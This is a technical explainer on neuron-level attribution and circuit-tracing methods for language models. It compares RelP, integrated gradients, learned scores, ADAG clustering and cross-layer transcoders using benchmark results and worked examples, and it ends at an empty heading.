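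Joint integrated gradients moves $a$ and $b$ from zero at the same time. At a fraction $\alpha$ of the way, $a = 2\alpha$ and $b = 3\alpha$. The slope for $a$ is $3\alpha$, which averages 1.5, so its score is 2 × 1.5 = 3. The slope for $b$ is $2\alpha$, which averages 1, so its score is 3 × 1 = 3, and the total is 6. The half rule gets the same scores without averaging by halving the gradient at every product, which here reduces the gradients from 3 and 2 to 1.5 and 1.

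Setting either $a$ or $b$ to zero on its own lowers $F$ by 6, so 6 is the right score for predicting a single ablation. The score should be 3 when the goal is to divide the output into shares. Conservation matters more when tracing paths through many layers, because without the half rule each gated MLP on a path doubles the path's score, making it 1,024 times too large after ten of them.

### Relevance patching

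RelP has the same form as attribution patching but takes its slopes from a simplified version of the network:

$$\text{RelP}(v) = (v - v')\,\frac{\partial m_{\text{frozen}}}{\partial v}$$

The forward pass stays the same. Only the backward pass changes, by treating some quantities as constants:

| Operation | What the model computes | What the backward pass does |
|---|---|---|
| Normalisation | each entry divided by the vector's overall size | freezes the size |
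| SiLU | $z\,\sigma(z)$, where $\sigma$ is the logistic sigmoid | freezes $\sigma(z)$ |
| Attention | a weighted sum of value vectors | freezes the weights |
| Gating | the product of two activations | halves the gradient |

The first rule prevents credit from vanishing at normalisation by treating the vector's size as a constant. Under the true gradients, the entries' scores sum to zero however much information the vector carries, because doubling every entry before normalisation leaves the result unchanged, apart from the effect of a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. With the size frozen, normalisation only multiplies each entry by a constant, so the scores add up to the output.

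The neuron from the first section, with a gate product of 2.0, an input product of 1.5 and an activation of 2.64, illustrates the effect of the SiLU and gating rules. The true slope of SiLU at 2.0 is 1.09, so gradient times activation gives the gate a score of 2.0 × 1.09 × 1.5 = 3.27. The input side gets 1.5 × 1.76 = 2.64, for a total of 5.91. RelP instead uses the frozen sigmoid, 0.88, as the slope, which lowers the gate's score to 2.64. It then halves both scores to 1.32, so the total equals the neuron's activation of 2.64.

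Arora, Wu and colleagues prove that RelP with the half rule conserves the total score, but the proof assumes a baseline of zero. With a counterfactual baseline, the half rule can underestimate an effect. If $a$ falls from 2 to 1 in the product example and $b$ stays at 3, then $F$ falls by 3. Attribution patching gives 3, but RelP gives only 1.5. An effect that has to pass through several gated MLPs would shrink by half at each one.

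RelP tracked real patching better than attribution patching did in most of Rezaei Jafari and colleagues' tests. For MLP outputs, switching from attribution patching to RelP raised the correlation with real patching from 0.006 to 0.956 in GPT-2 large and from 0.195 to 0.992 in GPT-2 small. The gains were smaller in the models with gated MLPs, from 0.910 to 0.952 in Gemma 2 2B and from 0.471 to 0.622 in Qwen2 7B. For attention outputs in GPT-2 small, attribution patching was slightly better, with a correlation of 0.979 against RelP's 0.962. None of these tests froze the attention weights.

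RelP takes as many passes as attribution patching, or one forward and one backward pass if the baseline is zero. Rezaei Jafari and colleagues also used it to find circuits of learned features in the small model Pythia-70M. It was about as faithful there as integrated gradients with ten steps. Arora, Wu and colleagues were the first to apply it to individual MLP neurons, in Llama 3.1 8B.

### Dual Path Attribution

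Jantsch, Koh and colleagues (2026) designed a related method for models with SwiGLU MLPs. They first called it *Dual Path Attribution* and later renamed it *Layer-wise Target Propagation*. It scores every head and neuron with one forward and one backward pass and needs no counterfactual input.

The method starts from the unembedding vector of the target token, $t$. The dot product of $t$ with anything written to the last layer's residual stream is its direct contribution to the token's logit. Going backward, each layer adds terms to $t$ for the indirect contributions that pass through it. At any layer, a neuron's score is then $h_j\,(d_j \cdot t)$, its activation times the match between its output weights and the current $t$. Leaving out normalisation, the backward step through neuron $j$ adds

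$$(d_j \cdot t)\,\big[\mu_{\text{up}}\,\mathrm{SiLU}(x \cdot g_j)\,u_j + \mu_{\text{gate}}\,\sigma(x \cdot g_j)\,(x \cdot u_j)\,g_j\big]$$

The two terms are the "dual paths", one through the neuron's input weights and one through its gate weights. The coefficients $\mu_{\text{up}}$ and $\mu_{\text{gate}}$ add up to 1. At the default of one half each, the method treats a gated MLP the same way RelP does.

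The main difference is in attention, where half of the credit goes through the value vectors and a quarter each through the queries and keys. A neuron can therefore receive credit for changing which positions a head attends to, which is impossible in RelP with frozen attention weights. However, the softmax approximation breaks conservation, losing about 2.3% of the score in each layer.

Jantsch and colleagues ranked all the heads and neurons of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct together, set everything below a cut-off to zero, and measured how much of the right answer's probability remained. Averaged over different cut-offs, their ranking kept 123.5% of the probability on factual prompts, against 81.4% for attribution patching. Like faithfulness, this measure can exceed 100% when the zeroed components include some that oppose the answer. On name completion, their ranking kept 86.9%, against 84.4% for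 attribution patching and 93.1% for ranking attention heads by the size of their activations. They did not include RelP in this comparison.

The check against exact patching covered only the 1,024 attention heads, where the correlation was 0.80 and the two top-20 lists shared 70% of their heads. The method also explains only a single logit, so it misses components that help the answer by suppressing competing answers. The default weights are a compromise, and heads and neurons were ranked best when about 80% of the credit went through gates, queries and keys.

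On a question-answering dataset with long contexts, the method reportedly took 129 seconds, while activation patching took 5,371. On short factual prompts, the method took 5 seconds and patching took 15. Patching every neuron in Llama would take far longer than 15 seconds, so these comparisons probably concern input tokens rather than neurons.

### Value neurons and query neurons

Static scores need no backward pass at all. Yu and Ananiadou (2023), in *Neuron-Level Knowledge Attribution in Large Language Models*, take the residual stream $r$ just before an MLP adds its output, and calculate how much one neuron would raise the log probability of the answer $w$ if the model stopped there:

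$$\text{value score} = \log p(w \mid r + h_j d_j) - \log p(w \mid r)$$

The probabilities come from applying the unembedding matrix directly to the vector. Including $r$ matters because a neuron's effect depends on what else the vector contains. Suppose four tokens have logits (1, 2, 3, 4) and a neuron adds (3, 1, 1, 1). The probability of the first token rises from 0.03 to 0.20. A neuron that adds (6, 4, 4, 4) has the same effect on the probabilities, although it adds twice as much to the first token's logit.

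Yu and Ananiadou compared the increase in log probability with seven other static scores on six types of facts, such as capitals and colours. For each sentence, they set the ten MLP neurons ranked highest by a given score to zero. In Llama-7B, the average probability of the right answer fell from 21.5% to 9.2% when they ranked neurons by the increase in log probability, and to 10.0% when they used the increase in plain probability. When they ranked neurons by the size of their activation, it was 22.9%. The plain probability score mostly selected neurons in the deepest layers, 23 to 31, while the log probability score selected neurons from layer 17 upwards.

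The weakness is that the score ignores every later layer. A neuron in layer 3 that detects a plural subject may matter only because later neurons read its output, and its score could be close to zero. Yu and Ananiadou therefore called the neurons that directly promote the answer "value neurons", and added a second score for the "query neurons" that activate them. An earlier neuron $i$ adds $h_i d_i$ to the residual stream, and a value neuron has input weights $k$, so the query score is

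$$\text{query score} = h_i\,(d_i \cdot k)$$

Setting 1,000 query neurons to zero lowered the probability of the right answer by 95% in both GPT-2 large and Llama-7B, while removing 1,000 random neurons lowered it by 1.1%. Most value neurons corresponded to words related to the answer, but few query neurons had a recognisable meaning. The formula assumes one set of input weights per neuron, but a SwiGLU neuron has two and multiplies their results. The formula also covers only one step, from a query neuron to a value neuron. Yu and Ananiadou did not compare their scores with gradient methods or with ablation of single neurons.

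In *ACE*, Yang, Fan and colleagues (2025) later used both scores to edit facts in GPT-J and Qwen3-8B. They studied two-step questions, such as which country an athlete's sport comes from, and concluded that the intermediate answer (the sport) works through query neurons that activate value neurons for the country. Setting the top-scoring 1% of neurons to zero reduced accuracy on related questions by over 90%, while doing the same to a random 1% reduced it by 9.47% in GPT-J and 8.19% in Qwen3-8B.

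### Learned scores

Arora, Acharya and colleagues (2026), in *Matryoshka Attribution*, train the scores by gradient descent while the model itself stays fixed. Every neuron, or other unit, starts with a score $s_i = 0$. Each training step then does the following:

1. Choose a random budget $k$ between 1 and one less than the number of units.
2. Give each unit a mask value $\alpha_i = \sigma(s_i + c)$, with the constant $c$ chosen so that the mask values add up to $k$.
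3. Run the model with each unit set to a mixture, $\alpha_i$ times its own value plus $(1 - \alpha_i)$ times its value on the counterfactual input.
4. Adjust the scores so that the model favours the original answer more strongly.

With four units, equal scores and a budget of 1, every unit keeps 25% of its own value. If training raises the first score to 3 and leaves the others at 0, the first unit keeps 69% and the others about 10% each. Because the budgets are random, one ranking has to work for circuits of every size, and each smaller circuit is contained in the larger ones. Because the units change together, the scores can also reflect combinations that ablating one neuron at a time would miss.

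The method is closely related to integrated gradients. When all the scores are equal, a random budget puts every unit at the same random point between its counterfactual and actual values. Arora, Acharya and colleagues prove that one step of ordinary gradient descent gives, on average, the integrated-gradients scores, up to a constant shift. Further training can then correct these scores.

Training takes many more passes than the other fast methods do. For neurons, Arora, Acharya and colleagues used 5,000 steps per task, each with a forward and a backward pass. Training also requires a dataset of counterfactual pairs, and it produces one ranking for a whole task, which does not explain an individual prompt.

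### Benchmark comparisons

The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark (MIB) compares methods for finding circuits. Its standard tests use attention heads and whole MLP blocks, or the connections between them, so they do not directly show which method is best for neurons. Arora, Wu and colleagues tested RelP on the connections in Llama 3.1 8B. The scores below are the average distance between a circuit's faithfulness and 1 across a range of circuit sizes, so lower is better. ARC is a set of school science questions.

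| Method | Names | Arithmetic | Multiple choice | ARC, easy | ARC, hard | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RelP | 0.01 | 0.00 | 0.11 | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.08 |
| Attribution patching | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.09 | 0.11 | 0.18 | 0.08 |
| IG-inputs | 0.01 | 0.00 | 0.14 | 0.11 | 0.22 | 0.10 |
| IG-activations | 0.01 | 0.00 | 0.13 | 0.30 | 0.37 | 0.16 |
| Random | 0.74 | 0.75 | 0.74 | 0.74 | 0.74 | 0.74 |

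Attribution patching does as well as RelP here on average, despite its poor correlations for MLP outputs in other models.

Matryoshka attribution leads MIB's official leaderboard with an average score of 5.6, against 1.95 for the runner-up. These scores are again for connections, and they measure the area under the faithfulness curve, where higher is better. A circuit that matched the full model at every size would score 1, so 5.6 means that the circuits exaggerate the model's preference for the right answer several times over. Arora, Acharya and colleagues acknowledge this flaw in the metric and add that large circuits dominate the score.

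They therefore introduced a second metric, compactness, which measures how often a circuit still scores the right answer above the wrong one and gives more weight to small circuits. They also extended the tests to individual MLP neurons and learned features in Llama 3.1 8B. Matryoshka attribution had the largest area under the faithfulness curve for every type of unit. On compactness, it was ahead of integrated gradients or close behind, depending on the type of unit. Choosing small budgets more often during training put it ahead on compactness but lowered its score on the first metric.

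In the tests on whole components, Matryoshka attribution and the weaker gradient methods ranked attention heads similarly but ranked MLP blocks differently. The choice of scoring rule therefore seems to matter most for MLP blocks, which contain the neurons.

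## Connecting neurons into a circuit in a language model

The scoring rules above produce a ranked list of neurons, but a circuit also needs connections between them. Arora and colleagues were the first to use RelP to weight the connections between individual neurons. They tested the neurons and connections on English grammar, then traced how Llama 3.1 8B answers a question that requires two steps of recall.

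### Choosing the neurons

The grammar test, which Marks and colleagues had used before, has four types of unfinished sentence:

| Input | Right verb | Counterfactual input | Right verb |
|---|---|---|---|
| The parents | are | The parent | is |
| The athlete that the managers | like | The athlete that the manager | likes |
| The athlete that the managers like | does | The athletes that the managers like | do |
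| The secretaries near the cars | have | The secretary near the cars | has |

For each type, Arora and colleagues averaged every neuron's score over 300 pairs of sentences and kept the neurons with the highest averages. They then set all other neurons to their average activations and measured faithfulness and completeness on 40 new pairs. Attention heads are not nodes in this graph, so they keep running during the ablations, and the circuits depend on them.

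Circuits made of neurons were far smaller than circuits made of MLP output coordinates in Llama and in Gemma 2 2B and 9B. The output coordinates' scores were concentrated in the last two layers. The neurons' scores were spread more evenly across the layers and included more extreme values, so a few top neurons could account for more of the effect.

With RelP, about 200 neurons were enough for near-perfect faithfulness and completeness, averaged over the four sentence types. Integrated gradients needed more neurons to match this, even though it used ten backward passes per example. RelP also did better than integrated gradients when the baseline was zero instead of the counterfactual sentences.

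Arora and colleagues examined the circuit for "The secretaries near the cars" using 500 nodes that they had chosen with integrated gradients. At "secretaries" and "near", the important neurons are mostly in middle layers and respond to whether a noun is singular or plural. One neuron in layer 17, for example, is active on plural nouns in several languages. At "cars", just before the verb, the important neurons are in the last layers and relate to the verb. One in layer 29 is active before forms of "to be" in English, Italian and Dutch.

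### Weighting the links

An edge's weight is the part of the target neuron's activation that comes from the source neuron. For a source $s$ and a target $t$ in a later layer, with activations $v_s$ and $v_t$,

$$\text{edge}(s \to t) = v_s\,\frac{\partial v_t^{\text{frozen}}}{\partial v_s}, \qquad \text{flow}(s \to t) = \frac{\text{edge}(s \to t)}{v_t}\,\text{RelP}(v_t)$$

The slope comes from RelP's simplified backward pass. The flow converts the edge's weight into a share of the model's output. For example, if the source's activation is 2.0 and the slope is 0.3, the edge's weight is their product, 0.6. If the target's activation is 3.0, the source supplies a fifth of it. If the target's score is 0.5, the flow along the edge is a fifth of that score, or 0.1.

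Dividing by $v_t$ also corrects for sign, since neurons in a gated MLP can have negative activations. A source that contributes −0.6 to a target with an activation of −3.0 has a negative edge weight even though it helps activate the target, and dividing gives a positive ratio of 0.2.

A source neuron can affect a target neuron directly, through the residual stream and attention heads, or indirectly, through neurons in the layers between them. The total effect includes both kinds of route, while the direct effect includes only the first. To calculate the direct effect, Arora and colleagues stop the gradient at every MLP between the two neurons, which treats the outputs of those MLPs as constants.

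Suppose neuron $c$ has an activation of 0.5. It gets 0.3 directly from neuron $a$ and 0.2 from neuron $b$, which gets all of its activation from $a$. The direct edges into $c$ are 0.3 and 0.2, which add up to its activation. The total effect of $a$ on $c$ is 0.5, so if we used total effects as edge weights, the edges into $c$ would add up to 0.7, because we would count the route from $a$ through $b$ twice.

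For two neurons at the same token position, we can write the direct effect in terms of the model's weights. Leaving out anything that attention heads carry, it is

$$\text{edge}(s \to t) = \frac{h_s\,\sigma(x \cdot g_t)}{2c}\Big[(x \cdot u_t)(d_s \cdot g_t) + (x \cdot g_t)(d_s \cdot u_t)\Big]$$

where $x$ is the normalised input to the target's MLP and $c$ is the frozen size by which the normalisation divides. The edge is strong when the source's output weights $d_s$ line up with the target's gate weights $g_t$ or input weights $u_t$. This is Yu and Ananiadou's query score, extended to a neuron with two sets of input weights.

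Llama's neurons form about 100 billion pairs at a single token position, far too many to weight. Arora and colleagues therefore started from the 1,000 highest-scoring neurons. They ranked the edges between them by size, kept a percentage of the largest, and dropped any neuron that lost all its incoming or all its outgoing edges. With direct effects, keeping the top 10% of edges gave faithfulness above 80% and good completeness. Total effects and integrated gradients both did worse.

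Arora and colleagues' ablation overwrites neurons and leaves the links between the remaining ones intact, so it tests the edges only indirectly. Edge scores determine which neurons remain, but the ablation would not detect a wrong weight between two neurons that both stay in the circuit.

Another way to score neurons is by their direct effects, which count only the routes to the output that bypass later MLPs. *The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit* (2026) does this in the small model Pythia-1b. It explains that direct effects undervalue neurons that work through later MLPs, while total effects can count the same contribution twice, once for an earlier neuron and once for a later one. The two rankings shared 42 of their top 50 neurons but only 356 of their top 1,024. The final circuit had 18 neurons, all in the top 35 of both rankings, so the choice of ranking made little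 difference, but it would matter more for a circuit of several hundred neurons.

### The capital of the state containing Dallas

Arora and colleagues asked Llama 3.1 8B Instruct 50 questions with an intermediate step, such as "What is the capital of the state containing Dallas?" To answer "Austin", the model presumably must infer that Dallas is in Texas, although "Texas" appears in neither the question nor the answer. Researchers had already used learned features to trace how a different model answers the Dallas question.

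There was no counterfactual question, so the baseline was zero. The target was the sum of the five highest logits, and the circuit included every neuron that accounted for at least 0.5% of this sum. Arora and colleagues also excluded 12 neurons by hand because these neurons appeared in every dataset and at many token positions. The choice of target may partly explain why they appeared so widely, since a neuron that raises all the logits gets credit when the target is a sum but not when it is a difference.

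The circuit for the Dallas question contained 257 neurons. Arora and colleagues selected 23 of them by hand, using automatic descriptions from an earlier project at the research lab Transluce. In that project, a language model wrote 20 candidate descriptions for each neuron. A second model, the simulator, predicted the neuron's activations from each description, and the researchers kept the description that gave the best predictions. The 23 neurons fell into six groups, which matched the categories from the earlier study of learned features.

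| Group | Neurons | Layers |
|---|---|---|
| Dallas | 2 | 0 and 5 |
| State | 6 | 0 to 21 |
| Capital | 6 | 3 to 20 |
| Texas | 2 | 6 and 21 |
| Say a capital | 4 | 17 to 23 |
| Say Austin | 3 | 30 and 31 |

A path with one neuron per layer could not represent this circuit, because layer 21 has four of the 23 neurons and 17 of the model's 32 layers have none.

To test the groups, Arora and colleagues multiplied the activations of all the neurons in a group by a constant and checked the model's answer. Changing five of the six groups this way could change the top answer, in ways that fitted the groups' names. For example, when they suppressed the Texas group, the model named the capital of another state. The "state" group was the exception, perhaps because "capital" and "Dallas" are enough to determine the answer without it.

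The steering results are less decisive than they may seem. Arora and colleagues tried six multipliers between −4 and 4 and showed selected results. A multiplier of −4 can push a neuron to a value it would never take without steering. They also didn't measure how well the 23 neurons produce the answer with all the others ablated, so we don't know how much the remaining 234 contribute.

Arora and colleagues then tested a single neuron from the "say a capital" group more systematically. They chose neuron 8079 in layer 23, which is described as "the phrase 'is' when referring to state capitals", and varied its multiplier from 0 to 2 on all 50 questions. On most questions, changing this neuron alone could switch the model's top answer from the capital to the state, for example from "Austin" to "Texas".

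### Neurons with misleading descriptions

Selecting neurons by their descriptions works only if the descriptions are good, and many are imprecise. One of the two neurons in the "Dallas" group has a description that is mainly about Houston, and one in the "say Austin" group is described as responding to words ending in "un". In the grammar circuit, a person looked at the text that activates one layer-19 neuron and concluded that the neuron responds to plural subjects such as "they", but its automatic description mentions "direct references to objects or concepts".

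Addition shows the problem more clearly. Arora and colleagues traced all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99 and looked for neurons whose scores depended on the last digit of the answer. For each neuron and digit, they measured the probability that the neuron scores higher on a random sum ending in that digit than on a random sum ending in a different one. A probability of 0.5 is chance level. For every digit from 0 to 9, at least one neuron had a probability above 0.9.

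The best neuron for sums ending in 1 reached 0.999, but its description is about the word "and" before lists. A neuron that reached 0.990 for sums ending in 7 has a description about years in discussions of US presidents. Arora and colleagues found both neurons because they already knew what to look for, whereas anyone choosing neurons by description would have missed them.

A language model can also select the neurons. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) uses RelP to trace signs of distress in Gemma 3 27B, then has Claude Haiku keep only the candidate neurons related to apology or distress. This saves labour but discards any neuron that doesn't fit the expected explanation, including neurons whose descriptions are wrong.

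### Grouping and describing neurons automatically

Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) tried to automate everything they had done by hand in the Dallas example. Their method, *ADAG* ("automatically describing attribution graphs"), starts from the same RelP circuits but groups all the neurons before describing them.

Each neuron first gets an attribution profile on every prompt, which consists of two lists of numbers:

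$$\text{input}_i = x_i \cdot \frac{\partial v}{\partial x_i}, \qquad \text{output}_j = v\,\frac{\partial y_j}{\partial v}$$

The input list gives an estimate of how much of the neuron's activation $v$ comes from each prompt token $i$, whose vector is $x_i$. The output list gives an estimate of how much the neuron adds to each of the top logits $y_j$. Both estimates use RelP's simplified slopes.

Earlier descriptions relied on the text around the token where a neuron was most active. Arora and colleagues found that this text is often not enough. In a sample of 128 neurons per layer in Llama, the preceding eight tokens explained a neuron's activation well only in the first three layers. They also found that the layer-0 neuron that contributed most to the next token was at an earlier position more than half the time.

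ADAG then compares the profiles of every pair of neurons. Let $a$ be the cosine similarity of their input lists and $b$ that of their output lists, with negative values set to zero. The combined similarity is the harmonic mean, $2ab/(a+b)$. If two neurons respond to the same tokens ($a = 0.9$) but have mostly unrelated effects ($b = 0.1$), their similarity is 0.18, whereas an ordinary average would give 0.5. If they push the answer in opposite directions, their similarity is zero. This is useful because the effects of promoting and suppressing neurons would partly cancel if they were steered as one group.

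The method averages the similarities over all prompts where both neurons appear, and a standard clustering algorithm then divides the neurons into groups. A person still has to choose the number of groups, which was 64 for the questions about capitals.

When ADAG divided the neurons into 64 groups, almost no pairs of neurons within a group had entirely opposite effects, compared with 10.3% for k-means, a common clustering method, on the raw profiles. ADAG's groups were also much more even in size. But many of them are not clearly separate. Their silhouette score, which measures how much closer neurons are to their own group than to the nearest other group, was only 0.19 on a scale from −1 to 1. ADAG forms the groups from the same profiles used to calculate this score, so the score can't show whether a group does a single job in the model.

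For each group, one language model writes up to 20 descriptions of the inputs and another writes descriptions of the outputs. As in the Transluce project, simulators predict the numbers from each description, and the score is the correlation between predicted and actual values. Arora and colleagues compared these descriptions with those of a human expert on eight hand-made groups from the Dallas circuit:

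| Descriptions of | Human expert | Language model |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs | 0.779 | 0.774 |
| Outputs | 0.648 | 0.812 |

The language model's advantage on outputs is probably overstated. Its score is the best of 20 attempts, selected with the same simulator that produces the final score. For outputs, Claude Haiku 4.5 both writes the descriptions and acts as the simulator, so the descriptions may work better with it than with another simulator.

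### Steering the automatic groups

On the Dallas question, Llama gave "Austin" a probability of 96.5%. Setting a group called "capital city first token" to zero changed the top answer to "Texas", at 93.4%. Setting the same group to zero on a question about California changed the top answer from "Sacramento" to "California", at 87.1%. Setting the "Dallas Texas" group to zero lowered "Austin" to 52.7% and raised "Oklahoma" to 22.1%.

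Of the 25 groups that Arora and colleagues tested on the Dallas question, only "capital city first token" changed the top answer. Five of the six hand-made groups had changed it, but those tests could use any of six multipliers, while the tests of the 25 groups used only zero.

A question about Georgia shows a possible use for these groups. In the ablations that had little effect, Llama preferred the wrong answer, "Georgia", to "Atlanta" by about 63% to 34%. Setting a group called "state name bias" to zero reversed the order, with "Atlanta" at 43.6% and "Georgia" at 34.0%.

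ADAG also worked on Qwen3 32B, which is four times the size of Llama 3.1 8B. The Dallas circuit was cleaner in Qwen, and setting the group "Austin Dallas capital" to zero reduced the probability of "Austin" from nearly 100% to 2.6%.

The results for addition were much weaker. Arora and colleagues rewrote their tracing code to run faster and traced all 10,000 sums in about six hours on four GPUs. They divided the neurons into 256 groups and tested those that were active on 18 + 24. Neither removing a group nor doubling it changed the top answer, and the probability of "42" never fell below 70%. One likely reason is that the model combines many rules of thumb. *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models* (2026) recounts that other researchers have found small sets of neurons that implement such rules, for example by detecting that a number falls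 within a certain range. If several groups support the same answer, removing one may change little.

The last test concerned unsafe medical advice. In the prompt, a user in a hurry has five pills left over and has forgotten which one to take next. Llama sometimes suggests taking pills without checking what they are. Arora and colleagues traced variants of this prompt, divided the neurons into 20 groups and steered each group on the original prompt. They generated 50 answers per setting and used Claude Haiku to judge them. Without steering, 28% of the answers were harmful.

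| Group, with its automatic label | Neurons | Harmful when set to zero | Harmful when doubled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pills safety redirect | 13 | 88% | 20% |
| Ridiculous-to-introductory | 23 | 12% | 90% |
| Urgent medication reminders | 51 | 0% | 52% |
| Safety refusal trigger | 22 | 28% | 66% |

The first group responds to the word "pills" and seems to steer the model towards safe advice. The second responds to "ridiculous", the user's word for the model's earlier advice, and makes harmful answers more likely. Some of the damage from steering was more general, though, since setting the first group to zero raised the share of incoherent answers from 5% to 21%.

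The other two labels are less helpful. Arora and colleagues concluded that the "urgent medication reminders" group is probably responsible for following instructions in general. Doubling the "safety refusal trigger" group more than doubled the share of harmful answers, the opposite of what its label suggests.

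## Native neurons or learned features as the steps of a path

The circuits in the previous section consist of Llama's own neurons. When Arora and colleagues traced them, most researchers had switched to tracing circuits through features, which a second network learns from the model's activations. In autumn 2026, several studies argued that neurons are much easier to interpret than those researchers had thought.

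### Why researchers moved away from neurons

Early attempts to interpret neurons in language models mostly failed. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata recalls two from 2023. Cammarata's own project at OpenAI found about 1.7% of neurons interpretable by its most generous measure. An Anthropic study of a small one-layer model rated neurons from 0 to 14, and the median neuron got 0, meaning the rater couldn't form any hypothesis about it.

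The usual problem was polysemanticity. In the best-known example, one neuron in an image classifier responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars.

The leading explanation was superposition, in which a network represents more concepts than it has neurons by giving them overlapping directions. For example, a layer with two neurons could represent three concepts with directions 120 degrees apart, at (1, 0), (−0.5, 0.87) and (−0.5, −0.87). When only the first concept is present, a later layer that takes the dot product of the activations with each direction gets 1 for the first and −0.5 for the other two, and a ReLU turns the negative values into zero. When the first two concepts are present together, each registers at only half strength. The scheme works as long as concepts rarely occur together, but the first neuron helps represent all three.

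Superposition is only one possible cause of the polysemanticity researchers observe in neurons. *Superposition is not "just" neuron polysemanticity* gives three others: concepts may have perpendicular directions that don't line up with the neurons, the network may represent concepts nonlinearly, or it may build compositional representations without separate features. In the first case, two neurons could represent two concepts without compression, yet both neurons would respond to both concepts.

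If superposition is the cause, one remedy is to train a wider network in which each concept can have its own unit. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) learns to rebuild a vector of activations from a small number of active features. A transcoder learns to predict an MLP's output from its input, so it can replace the MLP. *Sparse Transformer* (2026) compares the two on a model whose MLP output is, by design, a sum of a few known vectors. The transcoder's final error was 3.8 times lower than the SAE's, and the average cosine similarity between the true vectors and their closest learned counterparts was 52.6% higher.

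### From a transcoder to an attribution graph

*Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) presents the most developed method for tracing features. In one example, the model completes the prompt "The National Digital Analytics Group (N" with "DAG".

They first train a cross-layer transcoder (CLT). Each of its features takes its input from the residual stream at one layer and contributes to the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones. With $x^{\ell}$ the residual stream at layer $\ell$, the feature activations $a^{\ell}$ and the predicted MLP output $\hat y^{\ell}$ are

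$$a^{\ell} = \mathrm{JumpReLU}(W_{\text{enc}}^{\ell}\, x^{\ell}), \qquad \hat y^{\ell} = \sum_{\ell' \le \ell} W_{\text{dec}}^{\ell' \to \ell}\, a^{\ell'}$$

JumpReLU sets values below a threshold to zero and leaves the others unchanged. Training a cross-layer transcoder (CLT) minimises the squared error between the predicted and actual MLP outputs, plus a penalty for active features. Ameisen and colleagues trained CLTs with up to 10 million features for an 18-layer model and up to 30 million for Claude 3.5 Haiku. The largest CLT for the 18-layer model averaged 88 active features per token with a reconstruction error of 11.5%, while the largest for Haiku averaged 235 with an error of 21.7%.

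Replacing all the MLPs with the CLT gives a replacement model. On prompts that the 18-layer model completed correctly but with less than 80% confidence, the replacement model predicted the same next token half the time. Small errors in early layers accumulate in later ones.

For a single prompt, Ameisen and colleagues therefore build a local replacement model. At every layer and token position, they add the difference between the real MLP output and the CLT's prediction. They also freeze the attention weights and the normalisation divisors. These changes guarantee that the local replacement model gives exactly the same output as the original, however poor the CLT is, so the match doesn't show that the two models work the same way.

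The added differences become error nodes in the attribution graph. They have outgoing edges, because they affect later features and the output, but no incoming edges, so a trace that reaches an error node ends there.

The edge from a source feature $s$ to a target feature $t$ is

$$A_{s \to t} = a_s \sum_{\ell_s \le \ell < \ell_t} (d_s^{\,\ell})^{\top} J_{\ell}\, e_t$$

Here $a_s$ is the source's activation, $d_s^{\,\ell}$ is the vector the source adds at layer $\ell$, and $e_t$ contains the target's input weights. The matrix $J_\ell$ includes every route from the source to the target through skip connections and frozen attention heads, but excludes routes through MLPs. If the source has an activation of 2.0 and adds two vectors, one at each of two layers, that match the target by 0.1 and 0.2, the edge is 2.0 × (0.1 + 0.2) = 0.6.

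In a cross-layer transcoder (CLT) graph, the edges into a feature add up exactly to its input before the threshold. In Arora and colleagues' graphs, the target is a gated neuron, so they also have to freeze a sigmoid and divide the credit for a product between its factors. The CLT avoids these approximations, but its features themselves approximate the MLP.

The graph for even a short prompt can have millions of edges. Ameisen and colleagues convert the edges into shares of influence, add up each node's influence along every path to the output, and drop the weakest nodes and edges. This typically removes nine-tenths of the nodes and reduces the explained behaviour by 20%.

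They then group related features by hand into "supernodes". For example, three features that respond to the word "digital" in different cases and contexts can be grouped because only the word's first letter matters for the acronym. Automatic clustering did not produce all the groups they needed. In the simplified graph, a path leads from each of the acronym's three words to features for its first letter, and from there to features that promote "DAG".

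Finally, they test the graph by changing features in the original model, with the attention weights still frozen. Reversing the sign of either the "Digital" or the "Analytics" group weakened the group for "say DA_", as expected from the graph. On "Fact: Michael Jordan plays the sport of", suppressing either the "Michael Jordan" group or the "sport" group had a large effect on the logit for "basketball" but a smaller one on the other group. This fits a graph in which the two groups work in parallel.

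Suppressing features did not always change the answer as expected. When Claude 3.5 Haiku was adding 36 and 59, suppressing the features for a final 6 changed its answer from 95 to 98, as if the final digits were 9 and 9. By the same pattern, suppressing the features for a final 9 should have given 92, but the model answered 91.

Across many pairs of features, the influence calculated from the graph correlated at 0.72 with the effect that ablating one feature had on the other. When Ameisen and colleagues made the same change in the local replacement model and the original model, the effects one layer later were fairly similar, with a cosine similarity of about 0.8. The differences grew considerably over further layers, so a long path is less reliable than a single step.

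### How much of the graph consists of features

Ameisen and colleagues grade a graph with two scores. The replacement score is the share of the influence on the output that comes from the prompt's tokens through features alone. The graph completeness score averages the share of each node's input that does not come from error nodes, giving more weight to nodes with more influence on the output. This score is different from the completeness of a circuit, where lower is better.

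Suppose the output gets 80% of its input from one feature and 20% from an error node. The feature gets 75% of its input from the prompt's tokens and 25% from another error node. The replacement score is 0.8 × 0.75 = 0.6. The graph completeness score gives the output a weight of 1 and the feature a weight of 0.8, so it is (1 × 0.8 + 0.8 × 0.75) / 1.8 ≈ 0.78. The completeness score is higher because it gives partial credit for paths that start at an error node.

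Zhuo, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Layer TopK*, measured both scores for Qwen3-8B-Base on 100 prompts whose next token was not trivial to predict. They trained several CLTs that choose their active features differently. JumpReLU uses thresholds, Per-Layer TopK keeps the ten strongest features in every layer, and Cross-Layer TopK keeps the 360 strongest across all 36 layers.

| Method | Active features per token | Variance not explained | Replacement score | Graph completeness |
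|---|---|---|---|---|
| JumpReLU | 452 | 32.17% | 0.589 | 0.897 |
| Per-Layer TopK | 360 | 27.64% | 0.577 | 0.894 |
| Cross-Layer TopK | 360 | 27.07% | 0.617 | 0.902 |

Even with the best method, 38% of the influence on the output starts at error nodes. These errors are largest in the middle of the model. With Per-Layer TopK, unexplained variance was about 5–12% in the first few layers and over 40% in layers 15 to 19. Cross-Layer TopK activated more features in layers 15 to 19, but this lowered their unexplained variance by only 1.3 to 1.6 percentage points.

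### What learned features cost

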